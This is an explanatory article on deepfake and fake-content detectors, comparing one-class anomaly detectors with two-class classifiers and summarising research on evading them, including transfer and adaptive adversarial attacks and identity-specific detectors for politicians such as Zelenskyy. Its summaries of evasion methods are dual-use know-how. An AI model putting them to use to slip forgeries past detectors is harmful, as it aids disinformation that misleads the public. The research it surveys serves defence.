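# Anomaly detection for spotting fakes in one domain, and how well it resists evasion

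## How fake-content detectors work and how they are evaded

A fake-content detector is a program that estimates whether an image, video, voice recording or text is genuine, meaning that the stated camera or person recorded it, or that a human wrote it. Interest in such programs has grown with generative AI, which lets almost anyone produce convincing fakes at little cost. Most detectors learn the difference from large collections of genuine and fake examples, and researchers have shown many times since 2020 that a determined forger can get fakes past them. Some researchers instead model a single narrow kind of content, such as one politician's way of speaking or the images from one satellite, and flag whatever does not fit. They expect this to make the detector harder to fool.

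On 16 March 2022, in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into a news broadcast on the television channel Ukraine 24, as DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) recorded, and a fake clip spread in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. According to Holroyd and Olorunselu (2022), in *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war*, one copy drew more than 120,000 views on Twitter before Meta, Facebook's owner, confirmed that it had removed the video from its platforms. Ukraine's land forces had warned of this kind of fake two weeks earlier, and Zelenskyy responded to the video on Instagram the same day. The fake was crude, with a head set clumsily on a body that hardly moved. Fortune (2022) quoted John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital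 threats, who warned against assuming that later attempts would be as bad. Fakes of Zelenskyy still circulate, sometimes mixed with real footage. Full Fact's *Compilation video of Zelenskyy belly dancing includes AI deepfakes* (2026) traced one of three clips to his earlier career as a comic actor and found that the other two did not show him.

Software can examine a video like the surrender clip in two ways. It can measure how closely the video resembles known fakes, for instance in the faint traces that face-swapping programs leave in the pixels, or how far it departs from real footage of Zelenskyy in the way he moves his head and hands as he talks. The first method is more common, but it can fail on a clumsy forgery. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) reports that the best program from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2019–2020 contest with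 2,116 teams, had an accuracy of 1.7% on the surrender video. Nothing suggests that the video's makers had tried to defeat that program in particular.

### One class or two, one domain or many

A two-class classifier learns a boundary between genuine and fake examples. Its weakness is that the boundary depends on the fakes in its training data. Contestants in the Deepfake Detection Challenge trained their classifiers on 104,500 fake videos and 23,654 real ones, but the best entry was only 65% accurate on 4,000 videos the organisers had held back, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

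A one-class detector, or anomaly detector, learns from a single class, usually the genuine one, and flags whatever falls outside the region those examples occupy. Boháček and Farid built their model of Zelenskyy this way, from authentic video alone. Such a detector needs no fakes for training, so it cannot overfit to older ones. But it may flag genuine content that is unusual. For example, a president may gesture differently in a formal address than in an armchair interview. The modelled class can also be the fake one. A detector might learn the region occupied by one text generator's output and flag items that fall inside it.

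Tailoring a detector to one narrow kind of content is a separate choice from training it on one class or two. One could train a two-class classifier on real and faked videos of Zelenskyy alone, or try to build a one-class model of all camera photographs. In practice people often combine tailoring with one-class modelling, because it is easier to draw a boundary around a narrow class than a broad one, and because a single head of state may have plenty of genuine recordings but only a handful of fakes. But the combination makes evidence hard to interpret. If a one-class model of one politician withstands an attack that defeats a general classifier, the reason may be the one-class design, the narrow domain, or something else, such as the attacker not knowing what the model measures.

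### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Every detector gives each item a numerical score, and here a higher score means a more suspicious item. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags everything above it. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more genuine items. The share of genuine items wrongly flagged is the false positive rate. A catch rate is nearly useless without the false positive rate, because a program that flags everything catches every fake. Claims of resistance to evasion need a false positive rate for the same reason.

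To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that the detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. If three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine items score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. Attacks regularly push the AUC below 0.5, which means the detector tends to rank fakes as less suspicious than genuine items. Near 0, it does so for almost every pair.

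The AUC takes no account of how rare fakes are, and in most places they are rare. Suppose that 10,000 items pass through a detector and 100 of them are fake. The detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine items. It therefore raises 90 true alarms and, from the 9,900 genuine items, 990 false ones. Eleven alarms in twelve are wrong. In general, if a share *b* of items is fake, the detector catches a share *r* of the fakes and its false positive rate is *f*, then the share of alarms that are right is

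*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% at the same catch rate still leaves 99 false alarms against 90 true ones. If half of the 10,000 items had been fake, the original detector would have raised 4,500 true alarms and 500 false ones. Test sets are very often half fake, as the contest's 4,000 held-back videos were, so a detector can do well on a benchmark and still overwhelm a newsroom with false alarms.

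The rarity of fakes also limits the simplest response to evasion, which is to lower the detection threshold until disguised fakes are flagged again. When one item in a hundred is fake, an operator can't lower it far without flagging too many genuine items.

### What an attacker knows, and how much may change

Evasion means changing a fake so that a detector accepts it as genuine. This sometimes takes no skill. Carlini and Farid (2020) note in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* that ordinary image handling, such as resizing or recompression, often lowers the detection rate by more than ten percentage points. A more refined method is to create an adversarial example by altering the fake very slightly, choosing the change (the perturbation) so that it flips the classifier's answer but a person sees no difference.

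Researchers who test such attacks cap the size of the perturbation. An ordinary image file stores the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. If *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one, the usual cap is

max |*x′* − *x*| ≤ ε,

where the maximum runs over all pixels and colours. With ε = 8/255, a common choice, no brightness value may move by more than 8 steps out of 255. The cap keeps the picture looking the same to a person and allows a fair comparison between attacks. Without some such limit the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could "evade" the detector by swapping the fake for a real photograph.

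Carlini and Farid note that a forger seldom needs one particular image to pass. They describe a 17-year-old who invented a candidate for the US Congress and gave him a computer-generated face on Twitter; any plausible face would have served. Against a detector that catches 90% of fakes, such a forger would need ten uploads on average to get one through, without using any evasion technique. Repeated uploading helps much less when the forger needs a video of a particular president saying a particular sentence, because far fewer substitutes would be acceptable.

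Attacks differ most in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector and all its internal parameters, and can work out exactly which small changes move the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these but may be able to submit items and read the scores, which is how *Adversarial Deepfakes* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2020) defines the black-box case. This takes many submissions, which a service can limit or notice. Alternatively, the attacker may never touch the target, and instead prepare the fake against a substitute detector in the hope that it will fool the real one too. An attack is said to transfer when it succeeds on a detector other than the one it was built against. This happens because classifiers that learn the same task from similar data tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

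An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs against the particular detector under test, knowing how it works. The attacker may not have the detector's parameters, so an adaptive attack is not always white-box. An attacker who does have them may still run a stock attack that ignores the defence. Carlini and Farid take the view, standard in computer security, that a defence is of interest only if it holds against someone who knows it is there. A good result against stock attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

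### How general two-class classifiers fare

Carlini and Farid's early attacks mainly targeted a classifier that had looked like a breakthrough because, after training on images from one generator, it recognised images from ten others with an AUC of about 0.95. With full access to the classifier, they reduced its AUC to 0.0005 by changing brightness values by at most one step, the smallest change an image file can hold. A visible patch covering 1% of the image, the same for every picture, reduced it to 0.08. Tailoring an attack to an image took less than a tenth of a second. In a black-box test, without access to the target, they prepared images against their own weaker classifier (AUC 0.85), and those images reduced the target's AUC to 0.22. The changes they needed were roughly ten times smaller than those that fool a network trained to recognise everyday objects.

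They could make the classifier mistake half of the fakes for real by altering about 1% of the pixels, but they had to alter just under 7% to make it mistake half of the real images for fakes. One possible reason is that a generator's traces are easier to remove than to forge.

Fake-video detectors were no better at resisting evasion at the time. Hussain and colleagues, with full access to the detectors, evaded them 99% of the time with uncompressed fake videos. The kind of compression that video platforms apply defeated this attack, but a second version that accounted for compression worked.

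These results are old and concern old detectors, but larger models and better training data did not prevent evasion in a more recent test. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024, since revised), Mavali, Ricker and colleagues attacked four newer detectors under the conditions a forger would face. They had no access to the detector under attack, and they shrank and recompressed the images as social media do. Across 1,500 images, with pixel changes capped at 8/255, their strongest attack reduced the average AUC from 0.875 to about 0. Compression at a level typical of social media hardly changed that. Much harsher degradation weakened the attack, leaving an AUC of 0.28, but it also reduced the AUC on untampered images to 0.67.

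The AUC of 0 describes an attacker who both passes off fakes and discredits real photographs, because Mavali and colleagues also altered the genuine images to make the detectors more likely to classify them as fake. Still, average accuracy at the detectors' fixed threshold fell to about 1%. Since half of the images were fakes, the detectors can have caught at most about 2% of them.

The damage depended heavily on what the attacker had to work with. Perturbations that Mavali and colleagues prepared against several substitutes at once caused nearly all of the damage just described. With a single substitute, one detector's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.18 when the substitute shared its underlying image model, but only to 0.805 when the substitute used an unrelated one. Of the five attacks they tried, the least damaging relied on submitting images and reading the detector's scores, with at most 500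 submissions per image. The AUC of the commercial detector Hive, whose workings they did not know, fell from 0.989 to 0.766 on 200 images, a serious loss but far from a collapse. At a false positive rate of 5%, the share of fakes Hive caught fell from 99% to 30%.

A contest in 2026 produced a similar spread. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, report that their team's fake faces, with changes capped at 2/255, got past the organisers' detectors 90% of the time and rival teams' detectors 57.6% of the time. The rivals' detectors may have resisted better partly because they raised more false alarms, so the gap doesn't show that they were better designed. The team's own detector made that trade-off, recognising 99.4% of ordinary fakes but flagging so many genuine images that its final score was 0.70.

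In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) study mismatches between attacker and defender in data source, model architecture and class balance, which the name DUMB abbreviates. They trained five detectors of faked faces on one collection of videos and ran three attacks. The strongest attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when the attacker's substitute model had the same architecture as the target and the fakes came from the same collection. A different architecture lowered this to 89.8%. When the fakes came from a second collection, which the detectors had never seen, the attack succeeded 65.1% of the time with the same architecture and 66.7% with a different one.

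Taken at face value, this means an attacker who shares neither data nor architecture with the defender still fools the detector two times in three. The true effect is probably smaller, because Serrano and colleagues count every altered item that the detector gets wrong as a success, including those it would have gotten wrong unaltered. Even before the attack, their detectors performed worse on the second collection, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.95 on the first.

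The same study tested the most popular defence, adversarial training, in which the builder adds attacked images to the training data with their correct labels. Where attacker and defender matched, training on all three attacks cut their average success from 85.7% to 1.1%. On the second collection, the same training raised the attacks' average success from 53.0% to 59.1% with a matching architecture and from 55.8% to 60.8% without. Other mixtures of training data did a little better or a good deal worse, and none brought attack success on the second collection much below half. Performance on untampered items held up throughout. The detectors seem to have learned the particular disturbances in their training data, which helped little when the fakes themselves changed.

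In a less demanding approach, Mavali and colleagues kept one detector's design but replaced its underlying image model with a version that others had already hardened against perturbations. This raised the AUC under the strongest attack from about 0 to above 0.7, but lowered it from 0.914 to 0.844 on untampered images. Because fakes are usually rare, that drop would mean many extra false alarms.

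The best recent figure for a general classifier comes from a June 2026 paper, *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026). The paper first tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 against an attack that adds no noise to the images. Instead, the attacker adjusts the image generator until its output fools a substitute detector. Six of the seven detectors had accuracy between 48.7% and 66%, and the seventh, D³, reached 81.9%. The researchers then rebuilt D³ around evidence that such an attack tends to leave unchanged. They shuffled and rotated patches of the image to reduce the influence of its subject matter, added a branch that analyzes only the image's noise, and measured the shape of the distribution of its frequency components, including how heavy the tails are. Earlier detectors had mostly used averages and variances. Accuracy on the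 same attacked images rose to 97.15%, and it was between 91% and 95% on six other sets of attacked images.

The comparison is not quite even, because the rebuilt detector's training data included ordinary images from the same family of generators as the attack, while the original D³ ran with its published parameters. However, a rebuilt version that used only averages reached 85.3%, so the heavy-tail measurements do seem to account for most of the gain. On a separate benchmark of noise-based attacks, average precision (a summary of how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine items) rose only from 0.857 to 0.873. In the most important result, which they call preliminary, Shahjahan and colleagues attacked another detector they had improved in the same way, using fakes designed to imitate the heavy tails of genuine images. The share of fakes it caught fell by about 30%, so even a first attempt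 at an adaptive attack undid a good part of the defence's gain.

General two-class classifiers in 2026 can therefore do well against attacks that their builders anticipated, or that were prepared on a substitute detector very different from the target. They do much worse when the attacker has a close substitute or knows what they measure. A narrow anomaly detector has to be judged against attackers who know as much about it. If it has survived only attacks built to defeat general classifiers, its test was similar to an attack prepared on a very different substitute, which general classifiers also partly withstand.

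Boháček and Farid list resilience to adversarial attack among the advantages of detectors that model one person's identity, and there are three arguments for expecting narrow anomaly detectors in general to resist evasion better. First, a fake can get past a two-class detector by crossing its boundary at any point, whereas a one-class detector accepts only what falls inside a closed region around the genuine examples, which is harder to enter. Second, the domain limits what a fake can look like, because a forger who must imitate one president or one satellite cannot switch to an easier subject. Third, the attacker may not have the genuine recordings the defender used to build the model, and it is difficult to make a close substitute for the model without them.

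## Enclosing the genuine class: a direct test on edited photographs

The idea that a closed region is hard to enter came from research on spam and malicious files, a few years before deepfakes appeared. Detectors in that field usually reduce each file to a list of measurements, or features, such as how often certain keywords occur in a document. Each file becomes a point in a feature space with one dimension per measurement. The training examples, genuine and malicious together, fill only small parts of that space. A two-class classifier also has to label the rest, but its training doesn't determine which label an empty region gets.

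Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, showed how much an attacker can exploit these empty regions. They altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier that separates 3s from 7s labelled it a 7. The altered image barely resembled a 7, but it was far enough from the other 3s to be misclassified. In a more practical test, malicious PDF files got past a simple linear classifier almost every time once the attacker had added five to ten keywords.

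Biggio and colleagues used "blind spots" to mean regions that a classifier accepts even though they contain hardly any genuine items. They proposed penalising blind spots in training, so that the accepted region fits closely around the genuine files. An attacker would then have to imitate genuine files, which may be impossible without giving up the purpose of the attack, since a malicious PDF must still contain a working exploit. They expected this to cause some extra false positives.

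### A worked example

Suppose there are only two features, the genuine items fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and a fake sits at (4,0). A two-class classifier might put its boundary midway between the origin and the fake, on the vertical line *x* = 2. The forger can then get the fake accepted by moving it 2 units to (2,0), even though that point is 1 unit from the nearest genuine item. The classifier also accepts everything to the left of the line.

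If the detector accepts only points inside the circle, the forger has to move a distance of 3 to reach (1,0). The opposite design encloses the fakes in a circle of radius 1 around (4,0) and accepts everything outside it. This design is the easiest to escape, because a move of length 1 in any direction is enough. Some detectors of machine-written text and AI-generated images nevertheless enclose the fake class.

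Enclosing the genuine class helps even more against fakes that the defender did not anticipate. Suppose a new generator's output lies at (0,4). The line *x* = 2 and the detector that encloses the old fakes both accept these new fakes unmodified, but the fakes would have to move a distance of 3 to enter the circle around the genuine class.

But the protection is only as large as the distance between the fake and the genuine region. If a generator is good enough to put its fakes at (1.2,0), the forger has to move them only 0.2, and the defender can add little to that distance without flagging genuine items. For example, if the defender shrinks the circle to a radius of 0.8, the fake at (4,0) must move 3.2 instead of 3, but the smaller circle wrongly flags 36% of genuine items if they are spread evenly over the original one.

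### The one-class support vector machine

Real data seldom form a circle. A common tool for drawing a closed region of any shape is the one-class support vector machine, which compares a new item *x* with each genuine training example *xᵢ* through a similarity function, usually

*K*(*xᵢ*, *x*) = exp(−γ‖*xᵢ* − *x*‖²).

The similarity is 1 when the two coincide and fades towards 0 as they move apart. With γ = 1 it is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.02 at a distance of 2 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. The machine then computes

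*f*(*x*) = Σ *αᵢK*(*xᵢ*, *x*) + *b*,

where training sets the weights *αᵢ*, none of them negative, and the constant *b*, which is negative. It accepts the item if *f*(*x*) is above zero, so a high score here means a genuine-looking item. Far from all the training examples every similarity is practically zero, *f*(*x*) is about equal to *b*, and the machine flags the item. This is why the accepted region always closes.

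The builder chooses two settings, γ and ν. A large γ shortens the reach of each training example, so the region can follow a complicated shape, but it may also shrink to small patches around the training examples and exclude new genuine items. The setting ν caps the share of genuine training examples that may fall outside the region, so ν = 0.05 allows at most 5%.

A one-class machine ignores everything the defender knows about fakes, which can make it much less accurate. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015) found this on spam in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*. They described each email by whether each of 500 words was present, and allowed at most 1% false positives. Without any attack, a two-class machine did very well and the one-class machines did very badly.

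They combined the two kinds. Three machines score each input: a two-class machine, a one-class machine trained on legitimate items, and a one-class machine trained on malicious items. A fourth, also one-class, learns which combinations of the three scores are normal for legitimate items. On spam and malicious PDF files, the combined system did almost as well as the two-class machine when nobody was attacking, and its detection rate fell more slowly as the attacker made more changes. Russu, Demontis and Biggio later reported that a single support vector machine can also enclose legitimate data better if its similarity function is chosen well and the two kinds of error are penalized unequally.

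### The test on photographs

Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019), in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification*, applied the four-machine design to photographs. Their detectors had to tell unprocessed camera images from images that had been enlarged by a factor of 1.3, smoothed with a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it), or enhanced in contrast. None of these edits is a deepfake, and the photographs could show anything, so the domain was narrow only in that every genuine image came uncompressed from a camera.

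The features were 686 numbers describing how brightness differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another. Barni and colleagues had 7,997 photographs. They used 5,000 to train the first three machines, 1,000 to tune them, and 1,997 to tune, train and test the fourth. When tuning the one-class machines, they counted a missed edit as at least four times as bad as a false alarm, which favours a small accepted region.

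They then attacked 100 edited images of each kind with full knowledge of the detector. The attack estimates how each pixel influences the score, changes a limited share of the pixels in the direction that helps most, and repeats until the detector accepts the image. It always succeeded, against both the two-class machine alone and the combined system, so the design can at most force the attacker to distort the image more. The table gives this distortion as mean squared error, the average squared change in brightness per pixel on the scale from 0 to 255.

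| | Enlarging | Median filter | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC without attack, two-class machine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUC without attack, genuine-only machine | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| AUC without attack, combined system | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean squared error to evade the two-class machine | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Mean squared error to evade the combined system | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Ratio of the two errors | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
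| Pixels changed, two-class machine | 9.5% | 15.1% | 12.3% |
| Pixels changed, combined system | 13.4% | 25.1% | 15.1% |

The ratios follow from the paper's figures, which do not match its text. The text describes the increase as more than double for enlarging and contrast and almost double for the median filter.

Since mean squared error is a squared distance, the forger had to go roughly 1.3, 1.7 and 1.3 times as far, similar to the factor of 1.5 in the worked example. The increase is real, but the original distances were tiny. Even the largest error, 0.60, corresponds to a typical change of about 0.8 of a brightness step, which nobody could see. In a separate test, Barni and colleagues added faint random noise to their images, and that noise alone had a mean squared error of 0.3 to 1.

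A forger who did not know about the extra machines fared much worse. When Barni and colleagues attacked only the two-class machine, they fooled it every time, but the combined system accepted none of the resulting images. This is weaker evidence for hiding a one-class part behind an ordinary classifier than it looks, because they set the attack to stop as soon as an image crossed the boundary, and images that barely fool one detector are the least likely to fool another. A forger unsure of the target would push images further past the boundary, distorting them more, but they did not test this.

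### Whether the closed region did the work

The comparison is weaker evidence about closed regions than it first appears. Of the images that got past the combined system, the genuine-only machine would have accepted 1% for enlarging, 20% for the median filter and 23% for contrast. Most of the successful fakes therefore lay outside the closed region around genuine photographs. They got through because the attack had pushed the two-class score so far towards "genuine" that the fourth machine accepted the combination. The fourth machine encloses a region of score triples, and a forger can reach that region with a photograph that the genuine-only machine would reject.

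Barni and colleagues did not attack the genuine-only machine directly with full knowledge of it, which would be the obvious next experiment. Their results suggest that this would be harder than attacking the combined system, since so few of the successful fakes fooled the genuine-only machine by accident. But an attack aimed at that machine might find an easy method that the attack on the combined system did not need to find.

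The genuine-only machine would also be hard to use on its own, because it was less accurate than the others on compressed images. Barni and colleagues compressed their images in the JPEG format and measured how accurately each machine detected enlargement. At quality 85, a fairly ordinary setting, the two-class machine was 90% accurate, the combined system 88% and the genuine-only machine 71%. At quality 98, the genuine-only machine reached 87% and the other two reached 99%.

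This is probably because all of them had learned from uncompressed photographs, and compression moves a genuine photograph out of a tightly drawn region just as an edit does. As random noise increased, however, the two-class machine fell from 87% to 74% while the genuine-only machine stayed around 80%. The JPEG result matters more in practice because most photographs online are compressed.

The choice of features may have mattered as much as the closed region. Barni and colleagues also attacked an ordinary two-class neural network, which learns its own features from the pixels. Evading it took a mean squared error of 0.055 for enlarging and 0.094 for the median filter. Replacing the network with a two-class support vector machine on hand-made features raised the required error about 1.8 and 2.3 times, and adding the one-class machines raised it a further 1.7 and 2.7 times. For contrast adjustment,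 the network was harder to evade than the two-class support vector machine, at 0.347 against 0.27. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the attack on the network was different and had to fool it on only half of each image's patches.

The argument from 2013 was that an attacker who has to imitate genuine files may lose what made the attack worthwhile, but this did not happen with the photographs. An enlarged picture is still enlarged after a quarter of its pixel values have changed by a step or two, and it still shows what the forger wanted it to show. The detector measured fine pixel statistics, which the forger was free to change. Imitation interferes with the attacker's purpose only when a detector measures something the fake needs, as a malicious PDF needs its exploit.

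### Neural networks and blind search

Barni and colleagues left a neural-network version of their design to future work. Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) built one for network traffic rather than images in *Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks*. They combined an ordinary two-class network with two autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and rebuild one kind of data. One autoencoder was trained on normal traffic and the other on malicious traffic. Attacks again transferred poorly, as those prepared against the two-class network fooled it nearly every time but fooled the combined system less than 1% of the time. Attacks aimed at the combined system mostly failed outright, but the best succeeded 41% of the time on one dataset and 22% on the other.

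The highest achievable attack success rate may be above 41%. Nowroozi and colleagues ran several of the attacks, including the most successful one, at default settings. They also describe the attacker inconsistently, as having full knowledge in one place and as working in a black-box setting in another. They count the system as secure whenever an attack succeeds less than half the time, which is a generous standard if an attacker can try again. Their final stage is an ordinary two-class layer that learns from both kinds of traffic, so its accepted region need not be closed.

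Attacks of this type follow the slope of the detector's score and stall where it is flat, so the outright failures may not mean the detector is secure. Biggio and colleagues encountered this problem in 2013, when neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than support vector machines. The networks' apparent advantage largely disappeared when they added a term to the attack that pulled each malicious file towards regions where legitimate files are common.

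One-class scores are prone to the same flatness, because all similarities are close to zero far from the genuine examples. An attack that only follows the slope of the score can therefore stall far from the closed region, even when a path into it exists. Any test of a one-class detector should include an attack that moves toward genuine examples, but none of the eight attacks Nowroozi and colleagues used does this.

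Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, offer somewhat better evidence that one-class networks resist attack more than multi-class classifiers do. They trained three small image networks to recognise drones and flag everything else, then attacked them with full knowledge of the networks. Perturbations of the sizes earlier studies had used on multi-class classifiers had little effect, and attacks limited to brightness changes of 4/255 were only mildly effective. Raising the limit to about 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range, reduced all three networks almost to guessing, although the largest held out better than the others.

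Changes of that size are easy to see, so these networks were far more robust than the general fake-image detectors that fail at 8/255 or less. But the comparison favours them. Lau and colleagues suspect that one-class classification was the easier task, and their training data included some known non-drones, such as birds and airliners. A drone also differs from a bird far more than a good fake differs from a photograph, and Carlini and Farid had already found that a fake-image classifier was easier to fool than object recognisers.

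Closing the region can also hinder an attacker who sees only the detector's answers. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) tested this on digital watermarks, hidden patterns that mark an image as copyrighted. To find the boundary, such an attacker has to submit many strange-looking images and check whether the detector reports a watermark. The paper's detector answered at random whenever a submitted image was too far from ordinary variations of the original, such as compressed or brightened copies.

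In a test on 50 images, an otherwise very effective attack mostly failed to remove the watermark when the distance threshold was well chosen. If the threshold was too loose, the attack worked again. If it was too tight, the detector might reject honest copies, and the attacker could start to exploit the edge of the closed region. The method does not protect against an attacker who already has the detector's parameters.

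### Guarantees instead of attacks

Every result so far depends on how good the attack was. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid this by proving a limit on what any attack of a given size can achieve. Their network learns to estimate the signed distance to the edge of the genuine region, positive inside and negative outside. For the circle in the worked example the signed distance is 1 − ‖*x*‖, so the fake at (4,0) scores −3. They build the network so that its output can never change by more than the input moves:

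|*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ ‖δ‖.

A fake that scores −3 therefore cannot reach zero with a change smaller than 3, whatever method the forger uses. The same inequality guarantees a minimum AUC that can be computed from the unattacked scores alone. An attack of size ε can raise a fake's score by at most ε and lower a genuine item's by at most ε, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε.

They tested the method on small images of handwritten digits, treating one digit as genuine and the other nine as anomalies. The average AUC was 0.955 without an attack. The guaranteed AUC was 0.932 for changes of size 8/255, 0.784 for 36/255 and 0.575 for 72/255. Size here is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, so these figures are not comparable with the caps on individual pixels that most attacks use. On a 28 × 28 digit image, a size of 72/255 is equivalent to changing every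 pixel by about 2.6 steps on the 0–255 scale. The common cap of 8 steps per pixel allows changes about three times as large, for which they report no guarantee.

On real pictures the detectors performed too poorly for there to be much performance to guarantee. With small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the AUC was only 0.574 before any attack, and it barely exceeded 0.55 for a detector that treated cats as genuine and dogs as anomalies. Béthune and colleagues attribute this to their distance measure, because two photographs of cats can differ more, pixel by pixel, than a photograph of a cat and one of a dog.

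The results for individual digits are more encouraging for narrow detectors. At the largest attack size, the guaranteed AUC was still 0.96 for separate detectors of 0s and 1s, but only 0.14 for 2s and 0.24 for 8s. Perhaps people write 0s and 1s more uniformly than 2s, and a class whose members look alike is easier to enclose tightly.

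## Videos of one public figure

In the test on photographs, the forger could freely change fine pixel statistics because the forgery didn't depend on them. A forger has less freedom with how a person moves while talking, because viewers see it and the fake has to show some version of it. One person's habits of movement should also form a narrower class than all camera photographs. Several research groups have therefore built detectors that learn how a public figure moves in genuine footage and flag videos in which the person moves differently.

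How well these detectors work depends on how the forger made the video. In a face swap, the forger puts the politician's face on footage of somebody else, who supplies the head movements and expressions. In a puppet-master fake, also called reenactment, a performer's movements drive an artificial picture of the politician. Both therefore usually show another person's movements. In a lip-sync fake, the forger starts from genuine footage and redraws only the mouth to fit a new soundtrack, so the politician's own movements remain everywhere else.

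### Five American politicians

Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, built separate detectors for Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. They had between 2 and 13 hours of usable YouTube footage of each, mostly formal addresses, speeches and interviews in which the politician faced the camera. The open-source program OpenFace2 tracked the face in every frame and estimated the strength of 16 facial action units, standard codes for muscle movements such as raising the inner brow. The researchers added the head's up-and-down and sideways tilt, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips, for a total of 20 measurements. They left out blinking because it did not distinguish people well enough, and left-right turns of the head because these depend on whether the speaker is addressing one person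 or a crowd.

The detector ignores how much the politician smiles or nods and looks at which movements go together. For two measurements *a* and *b*, it computes the correlation over the frames *t* of a 10-second clip:

*r* = Σ(*aₜ* − *ā*)(*bₜ* − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*aₜ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*bₜ* − *b̄*)²),

where *ā* and *b̄* are the averages over the clip. The result is 1 if the two measurements rise and fall together in proportion, −1 if one rises as the other falls, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Obama, for example, tended to tilt his head up when he smiled and down when he frowned. Twenty measurements form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so each clip becomes a point in a space of 190 dimensions, and a one-class support vector machine encloses the points of one politician.

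Agarwal and colleagues had two reasons for not training a two-class support vector machine. A good one would need a broad collection of fakes of the same person, which is impractical to gather while the techniques for making them change so quickly. If the second class were videos of random people instead, they expected the machine to miss nearly all lip-sync fakes. In a two-dimensional plot of the clips, a boundary between Obama and random people would put nearly all the lip-sync fakes of Obama on his side. They inferred this from the plot and do not report training such a machine. If they are right, lip-sync fakes would also need to change less than videos of strangers to get inside the closed region and evade detection.

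The submitted draft of *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* gives the following results for Obama. Segments are longer stretches of video, and the detector scores each one by the median score of its clips.

| Genuine Obama against | AUC, 10-second clips | AUC, whole segments | Genuine clips wrongly flagged if 10% of the others pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random people | 0.95 | 0.98 | 13% |
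| Comic impersonators | 0.94 | 0.99 | 16% |
| Face swaps | 0.95 | 0.99 | 13% |
| Puppet-master fakes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Lip-sync fakes | 0.83 | 0.93 | 40% |

The last column shows that, despite its high AUC, the detector wrongly flags 70% of genuine clips when its threshold is set to let through only 1% of lip-sync fakes. For the other four politicians, the average AUC on clips ranged from 0.92 for Trump to 0.98 for Warren, but those tests included no lip-sync fakes.

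The impersonators are relevant to evasion because they try to move like the politician. Agarwal and colleagues also used the impersonators' videos as the base for their face swaps, so those fakes combined the politician's face with a deliberate imitation of the politician's mannerisms. The detector still separated them from the real politician about as well as it separated random people. But comedians exaggerate the mannerisms an audience notices, and none of these impersonators was trying to match the 190 correlations the detector uses.

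Keeping only the 29 most useful correlations raised the AUC for lip-sync detection on clips from 0.83 to 0.95. But those 29 were chosen by testing candidates on a sample that included all three types of fake. A defender who has never seen the fakes could not do this, so 0.83 is the fairer figure for a pure one-class detector.

Heavy recompression lowered the AUC on clips only slightly, to between 0.92 and 0.97 with the 29 correlations. Pixel-level detectors often fail on recompressed video, but a smile can still be measured when the picture is blurry. A change of setting lowered the AUC far more. It averaged 0.91 on videos in which Obama still faced the camera but spoke on different occasions. On interviews in which he looked at the interviewer, paused more and glanced down, it fell to 0.61, close to guessing, and retraining with these interviews included raised it only to 0.82. This weakness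 helps a forger little, but an operator who relied on the detector would wrongly flag many genuine interviews.

### Adding hands and voice

Boháček and Farid extended this design to protect Zelenskyy. They collected 506 minutes of genuine video: 91 minutes of public addresses, 207 of press briefings, 47 from a bunker and 161 from an armchair. They added 12 gesture measurements to the 20 facial ones. The new measurements are the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists, relative to the size of the speaker's body. The 32 measurements give 496 correlations: 190 within the face, 66 within the arms and 240 between the two.

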